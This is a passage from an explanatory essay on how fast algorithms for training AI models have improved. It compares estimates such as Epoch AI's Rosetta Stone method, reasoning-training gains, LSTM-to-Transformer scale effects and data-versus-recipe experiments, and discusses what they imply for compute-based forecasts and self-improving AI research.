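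Even so, Scher and Shah expected similar rates for the following year, 20× and about 13× respectively. Shah agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up progress, but added that benchmark scores probably exaggerate that progress, because developers increasingly train for the tests and test questions leak into training data.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Individual benchmarks are a poor basis for long trends, because models reach near-perfect scores within a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a group that includes Shah, addressed this by placing models on a common scale even when they had taken different tests. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability *C* and the benchmark's difficulty *D*:

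score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

Here σ is the S-shaped function that Erdil and Besiroglu used for image classifiers, and α describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Many models were tested on several benchmarks, and these overlaps make it possible to estimate all the capabilities and difficulties together. The fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

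They then related capability to training compute *F*:

*C* = *k* × ln(*F*) + *b*

The slope *k* is the benefit of more compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δ*b*/*k*). The estimate of *k* comes from comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama series. Models in one generation share a training recipe, so differences in algorithms can't distort the slope, which answers part of Whitfill's objection. The average *k* was 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

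The other methods they tried gave quite different results.

| Method | Central estimate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Slope *k* from three Llama generations | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Slope *k* from all models together | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× |
| Direct observation of models with similar capability | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| Regression of capability on compute and date | 20× | 7× to 40× |

A smaller *k* implies faster algorithmic progress, because compute then explains less of the improvement. The Llama 2 models alone give a *k* of 0.20 and a rate of 4× a year. The Llama 3.1 models alone give 0.12 and 20×, and Ho, Denain and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 differs. Using all models together avoids relying on so few data points but raises *k* artificially, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms. This overlap also makes it hard for the regression on compute and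 date to separate the effect of compute from that of algorithms.

Direct observation is close to Scher's method. Ho, Denain and colleagues consider it less reliable than the Llama method because it fits each line to few models, while Scher points out that the Llama method estimates its crucial slope from only 12. Both criticisms are fair. Direct observation can also be badly wrong over short periods. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, a year's improvement would be a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million.

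Ho, Denain and colleagues left models trained by distillation out of their main estimate. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, so counting only the smaller model's compute leaves out some of the compute involved. Scher thought this exclusion was unprincipled for catch-up progress, because developers will in practice use existing models to train new ones. When Ho, Denain and colleagues included the distilled models, their central estimate changed little, to about 5× a year. Distillation may still matter, because developers often don't disclose whether they used it, and some of the supposedly undistilled models may have been distilled too.

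### The missing measurements of post-training

Reasoning ability comes largely from post-training, the later stages that shape a model for particular tasks. None of these estimates fully covers post-training, and a complete one would need compute figures that developers rarely publish. Scher's compute figures generally cover only pre-training. This omission matters little if post-training used less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training, which Scher believes was true for the vast majority of these models. It matters more for models such as Grok 4, whose post-training was much larger.

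Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the gain from reasoning training separately in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to work through problems step by step before answering. Ho and Berg fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores across OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much compute a model without reasoning training would need to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, such a model would need about 9 times the compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. Across several models and benchmarks, the gain was roughly 10×, though individual estimates for Claude models ranged from 1× to 100×.

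For Claude, reasoning training and letting the model think longer when it answers contributed about equally to the gain. The two effects multiply, so each was worth roughly 3×. This calculation assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, which Anthropic has not confirmed. The benefits were large in mathematics, but about a tenth of the benchmarks Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement.

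The 10× is a one-time gain from a new technique, so forecasters can't use it as a yearly rate, but it shows that an estimate limited to pre-training can miss a large gain. Epoch AI's capability index, which uses the *Rosetta Stone* method, is consistent with this. The frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). The difference has several causes, including longer thinking and more training compute.

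### Three figures that happen to agree

Three well-known estimates are lower, at around 3× a year, but Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that they agree largely by coincidence, because they measure different things. The three are the 2024 finding that compute requirements halve about every 8 months, a guess of about 4× a year by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and an estimate of 3× a year in *The Price of Progress* by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025).

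Gundlach and colleagues studied the price of running models, not of training them. They multiplied the number of tokens a model used on a benchmark by the price per token, and found that the cost of reaching a given score fell 5× to 10× a year between 2024 and 2025. Some of that fall came from competition between sellers. To reduce this effect, they looked only at open-weight models, which sell closer to cost because any company can host them. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left about 3× a year.

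Developers can make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train. They can train a small model for much longer than usual, or distil it from a large one. Both methods cost more beforehand but make each later answer cheaper. Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of the 3×, because as the largest models improve, so do the small models distilled from them.

Amodei's figure does concern training, but Byrnes suspects that it counts some gains twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, then buys many more chips, and the new connections between them lower this to 40%. If its engineers raise it back to 60%, that is a real 1.5× improvement. But a forecaster who assumed that the new chips would run at 60% has already counted this gain and should not multiply by 1.5 again. Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models and doesn't know whether Amodei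 counts this way. He thinks the 2024 estimate partly reflects old improvements that became more valuable as models grew.

Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small open training project that matches GPT-2's performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training nanochat costs about $73, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. That 600-fold fall works out to about 2.5× a year, in line with the usual figure for algorithmic progress. But Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for 6× of the fall, which would leave about 100×, or 1.9× a year. He attributes part of the remainder to software that makes better use of the chips without reducing the number of operations. If he is right, the fall in cost overstates algorithmic progress.

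### A best guess of 10×, and its use in a forecast

In February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed the available estimates for Epoch AI and found ranges spanning about 1.1× to 300× a year. Ho, who led the 2024 paper, called Whitfill's objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" of it. By then, Whitfill and two colleagues had published a statistical estimate with a central figure that was also 3× a year and an interval from 2× to 40×.

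Ho still believes that algorithms improve several-fold a year, because different methods all give high rates. He also compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, which used about as much training compute but did much better on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. From this he infers a rate of 2× to 5× a year. The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because Scher's estimate and the *Rosetta Stone* estimates both rely on Epoch's figures for training compute.

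Ho's best guess for all training, including post-training, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. He admits that his guess might change from one day to the next. It is higher than most central estimates from statistical models, partly because he allows for post-training gains that nobody has measured well.

The earlier example had 12 orders of magnitude to cover, with physical compute growing 3.6× a year. Ho's best guess then gives a wait of about 8 years, the low end of his interval gives 14, and the high end gives 5. *Trends in AI* puts the growth of frontier training compute at 5× a year, which would shorten the 8-year wait to about 7 years and the 14-year wait to about 12, but would hardly change the 5-year wait.

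A catch-up rate may not belong in this calculation. The formula treats a tenfold gain in efficiency as equivalent to a training run ten times larger, but this equivalence doesn't hold for gains from distillation. Suppose the largest model so far took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and a developer distils it into a model that performs equally well using only 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a tenfold catch-up gain, but a developer with 10²⁵ FLOP still can't use distillation to match a 10²⁶ FLOP model, because no such model exists to distil.

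Eli Lifland left distillation out for this reason in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025), which he wrote to update the timelines forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. He found rates of about 2.5× to 3.5× a year on general text and knowledge tests but more than 10× in mathematics and coding. He gave most weight to the general tests and settled on about 4×, then raised it to 6.3× to allow for improvements that help more at larger scales. At that rate, the wait in the example is about 9 years.

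But frontier progress isn't necessarily slower than catch-up progress. Scher notes that if extra compute brings diminishing returns at the frontier, matching a better algorithm with compute alone could take an enormous amount, which would make the algorithm's contribution very large. The catch-up rate is more directly useful for predicting when developers with modest resources will be able to reproduce a capability that a leading company already has. *The Closing Window* (2026) uses the range from 3× to 60× this way, arguing that governments which restrict training runs above a compute threshold would have to keep lowering the threshold.

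## What the measured gains consist of: new algorithms, larger training runs or better data

The estimates so far measure how much less compute newer models need, but they don't show what caused the reduction. In the 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho compares two language models released almost six years apart, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. At Ho's best guess of 10× a year, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient. Its design is more elaborate, but both models are Transformers, and Ho doubts that their differences could account for a factor of a million.

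### Rebuilding the gains from individual innovations

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to reconstruct the 22,000× gain that Ho and colleagues had inferred from published results. They took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and retrained the model to see how many times as much compute it needed to reach the same loss. That multiple is the newer component's compute-equivalent gain.

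Most of these gains were small. The largest, 1.87×, came from moving normalisation earlier in each layer. Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range. A newer rule for adjusting the parameters gave 1.67×, and a newer way of representing word order gave 1.44×. Different learning-rate schedules changed the result by less than 5%.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together, along with the gain from switching to Transformers, gives 21.7×, but when Gundlach and colleagues compared the complete modern model with a complete older one, the difference was only 7.9×. They liken this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run worse there than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so swapping one part exaggerates how much that part has improved. Including published estimates for three things they didn't test (better data, better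 ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token) brings the total to about 76×, still only about 1/290 of 22,000×.

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the rest of the gains in larger models. Before Transformers, the standard language model was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. The team trained both kinds in a range of sizes and measured how loss fell as compute (*C*) rose. After subtracting the loss that no model can avoid, they found that the LSTM's loss fell as *C*^(−0.067) and the Transformer's as *C*^(−0.093), so the Transformer's compute advantage widens with scale. The advantage was 7.9× at an easy loss target and 29× at a harder one, and they estimated from the fitted curves that it was about 77× for the largest runs of 2017. Putting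 four older components back into the Transformer barely changed its exponent, so the improvements that replaced them seem to be worth about the same at any scale.

The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between model size and data. An influential 2020 paper from OpenAI advised them to spend most extra compute on larger models. The Chinchilla law of 2022 implied that data should grow as fast as model size. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that following the older advice at 2023 scale would take 3.7× more compute for the same loss, more than twice Ho and colleagues' highest figure. Neither figure comes from an experiment, and nobody knows how many developers followed either rule.

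Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated all the gains to a 2023 training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Because the gains multiply, the last column gives each gain's share of the total measured in orders of magnitude.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Dividing compute by the Chinchilla law | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× | 12% |
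| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. A gain of 3,360× over the eleven years from 2012 is about 2.1× a year. Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000× is 6.5 times larger and covers only the nine years from 2014, so the yearly rates differ by more than they would if the periods were equal.

The main weakness is the extrapolation. The largest models had 29 million parameters and took about 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, roughly 100,000 times less than the run for which the table gives gains. Over that distance, small errors in the exponents produce large errors in the total. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the exponents by 25% up or down, while holding fixed the loss they had measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. A cruder test, which also shifts the curve within the range they had measured, gives 17× to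 2.16 million×. The narrower range is the better guide, and it includes 22,000×. The experiments therefore show that scale-dependent gains could be large enough to explain the earlier estimate, but they don't establish the total precisely. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train Transformers at scale and have published very little on scaling LSTMs, so better tuning might close some of the gap between the two.

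### Steady progress from a single invention

If new methods improve faster with compute than old ones, measured efficiency can keep rising for years after the last invention. Suppose error falls as *C*^(−*a*) under an old method and as *C*^(−*b*) under a new one, where *C* is the compute spent on the new method and *b* is larger than *a*. To match the new method's error, a developer using the old one needs an amount of compute *C*′ such that

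*C*′^(−*a*) = *C*^(−*b*), which gives *C*′ = *C*^(*b*/*a*)

The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the two amounts:

gain = *C*′ ÷ *C* = *C*^(*b*/*a* − 1)

Real curves also have constants in front, which make the gain larger or smaller but don't affect how fast it grows.

If *b*/*a* is 1.35, for example, the gain grows as *C*^0.35. Compute for notable models has grown about 4.1× a year, and 4.1^0.35 is about 1.6, so a researcher would measure algorithmic progress of 1.6× a year even if nobody invented anything new. (The measured exponents for Transformers and LSTMs have a slightly higher ratio, about 1.39, which gives 1.7×.) If compute grew only 1.5× a year, measured progress would fall to about 1.15×, and if compute stayed constant, it would stop. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that a change in the exponent has the same effect as faster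 growth in compute. In this example, compute growth of 4.1× a year with the new method is equivalent to 6.7× a year with the old one.

Most published estimates can't detect this because they assume that better algorithms multiply compute by the same factor at every scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix to the *Rosetta Stone* paper that progress might instead increase *k*, the benefit of extra compute. They left that question for future work because it would require comparing models at very different scales.

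The measured rate also depends on which old method a researcher uses for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% each year, but they are always about 2× as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so the measured rate of progress against that baseline is zero.

A forecaster therefore has to measure progress against the same methods that the compute requirement assumes. Cotra stated her requirement in terms of 2020 algorithms, and by 2020 the leading language models were already Transformers. Most of the gain in the table comes from the Transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs, which doesn't lower that requirement. So a rate measured from 2012 can overstate how quickly the requirement will fall, even if the measurement is accurate.

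The figure of zero may be too pessimistic, though. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grew with compute, reaching 7× at 10²² FLOP in one and 20× at 10²⁰ in the other. If either is right, efficiency has also been rising relative to ordinary Transformers, and even more of past progress depended on scale. Using figures from an earlier version of *On the Origin*, *Notes* also estimates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months from 2017 to 2025 as training runs grew, but would have doubled about every 13 months if they had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Almost all of that slower gain would have come from the switch to Transformers.

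### Old and new recipes, old and new data

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data and left it out of the 3,360× figure. Yet Beren Millidge had argued in 2025 that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is better data. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages, but now they use heavily processed and synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to do, and pay specialist companies large sums to produce it. Millidge pointed out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better.

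Ho finds the argument strongest for synthetic data and distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the original model's performance with about 3% of its training compute. But Ho is not fully convinced, because some estimates that try to exclude distilled models still show very fast progress.

Millidge offered no measurements, but proposed training old and new model recipes on old and new datasets to see which change matters more. In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published such an experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025 they chose a public model recipe, from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's, and a public dataset. The oldest dataset contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest came from much larger crawls of the web, filtered by a program trained to identify the pages that help a model most. Patel and Han trained models on combinations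 of recipe and dataset with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, since losses on different datasets are not comparable.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data gave a 12.0× gain in compute efficiency, and six years of better model recipes gave 3.7×. Changing both together gave 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years, rather than the 44× expected from multiplying the separate gains. By these figures, a developer who already had the 2025 data would gain only about another 1.25× from the 2025 recipe. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because adding a model effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But forecasters multiply gains in compute efficiency rather than in scores, and the efficiency gains clearly overlapped, much as they did when Gundlach and colleagues combined their components.

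Patel and Han's figure of 1.57× a year is well below the usual 3×, and they give several reasons why small runs may miss gains. Some changes to the model matter only for large networks or long texts. Others made large training runs possible by keeping them from breaking down or running out of memory, which doesn't help runs small enough to work anyway. The experiment also left out better ways of splitting text into tokens and didn't count reductions in the cost of running models.

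The same caution applies to the 12.0× for data. A small model can't absorb much, so it benefits from a careful choice of text, while a large one may learn something even from poor text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested this on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They trained models on the raw sample and on five filtered versions. Small models did better with filtering, but from about 330 million parameters upward, models that trained for long enough did best on the raw sample. They project that for the full archive of 240 trillion tokens, the unfiltered data would beat a standard filter only at around 10³⁰ FLOP, far above today's largest runs. Filtering is therefore still useful at the frontier, but a gain measured at 10¹⁹ FLOP may be smaller there.

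The measured gain from better data also depends on the choice of benchmarks, because part of that gain comes from matching the training text to the test. Models trained on The Pile, a dataset that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than models trained on the older collection of web pages linked from Reddit, probably because the benchmarks consist mostly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English.

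These results conflict less with *On the Origin* than they seem to. Most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues found comes from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, while Patel and Han start in 2019, when GPT-2 was already a Transformer. Architecture plausibly contributed most before 2019 and data afterwards. In both experiments, the many later adjustments to the Transformer also made little difference in small models.

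### What this means for forecasts

Compute-based forecasts add the growth of physical compute to the growth of algorithmic efficiency as if each could change without the other. If gains depend on scale, slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress. Suppose the gap of 12 orders of magnitude is now counted in FLOP for an old method, and developers already use a new method with an exponent ratio of 1.35. If compute grows 4.1× a year, algorithmic progress is 1.6× a year and closing the gap takes about 14 years. If compute growth drops to 1.5× a year, algorithmic progress drops to 1.15× and the wait is about 50 years. A forecaster who kept algorithmic progress at 1.6× would expect a wait of about 31 years. New inventions would shorten all three waits.

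Mertens and colleagues also warn that slower growth in compute could considerably slow progress at the frontier. In their data, the training compute of the top-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold between the first and last periods, far more than the efficiency gain that all developers shared. Larger scale alone could account for the whole improvement in the top score. But they assume that efficiency gains are the same at every scale, so they can estimate the direct effect of compute but not whether the efficiency gains also depended on it.

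Slower growth in compute might also make good algorithms harder to find. An improvement that gives a 100× gain in a huge run may give almost none in a small experiment, so researchers could easily dismiss it. But Forethought notes that larger runs may also open up kinds of improvement that nobody could have noticed before, so the historical rate could either overstate or understate future progress. Scale dependence also means that a legal limit on the size of training runs would hold back capabilities for longer than a steady algorithmic gain of 3× a year implies.

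Ho objects to the scale-dependent account on the grounds that capabilities rose in the year before his February 2026 review without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily. If data is the main source of recent gains, forecasters need to know whether the supply of good data can keep growing. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suspect that filtering web text is a one-time gain, since developers can pick out the best of a fixed stock only once. They are more hopeful about post-training data, such as simulated tasks with automatic scoring, because developers can keep producing it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that post-training data will also become harder to improve. Developers have mostly improved data by extracting what human experts already know,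 and beyond the level of the best experts they will have to create better examples from scratch. The essay predicts that this will slow progress but not stop it, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one, and a model can produce better examples than its usual output by thinking for longer.

Both explanations affect whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating their own progress without more computing power. Ho thinks that if software improves 10× a year instead of 3×, past research looks more productive, which makes such a feedback loop more likely. But if much of the improvement came from larger training runs, research contributed less to it, and on balance the new evidence has led Ho to consider the loop less likely than before. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the limit with an extreme case, capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality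 of algorithms and *T* is training compute. Better algorithms help until *A* equals *T*, after which capability stays at *T*² until compute grows. They also suggest that this limit might be avoidable. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because runs were getting larger, and with fixed compute they might find ones that suit small runs. Ho and Whitfill point out that automated researchers might also improve the data by checking it and building new training tasks. Ho suspects that large gains at fixed compute are hard to find, since human researchers would otherwise have found them already, but he doesn't rule out that far more capable AI researchers could find them.
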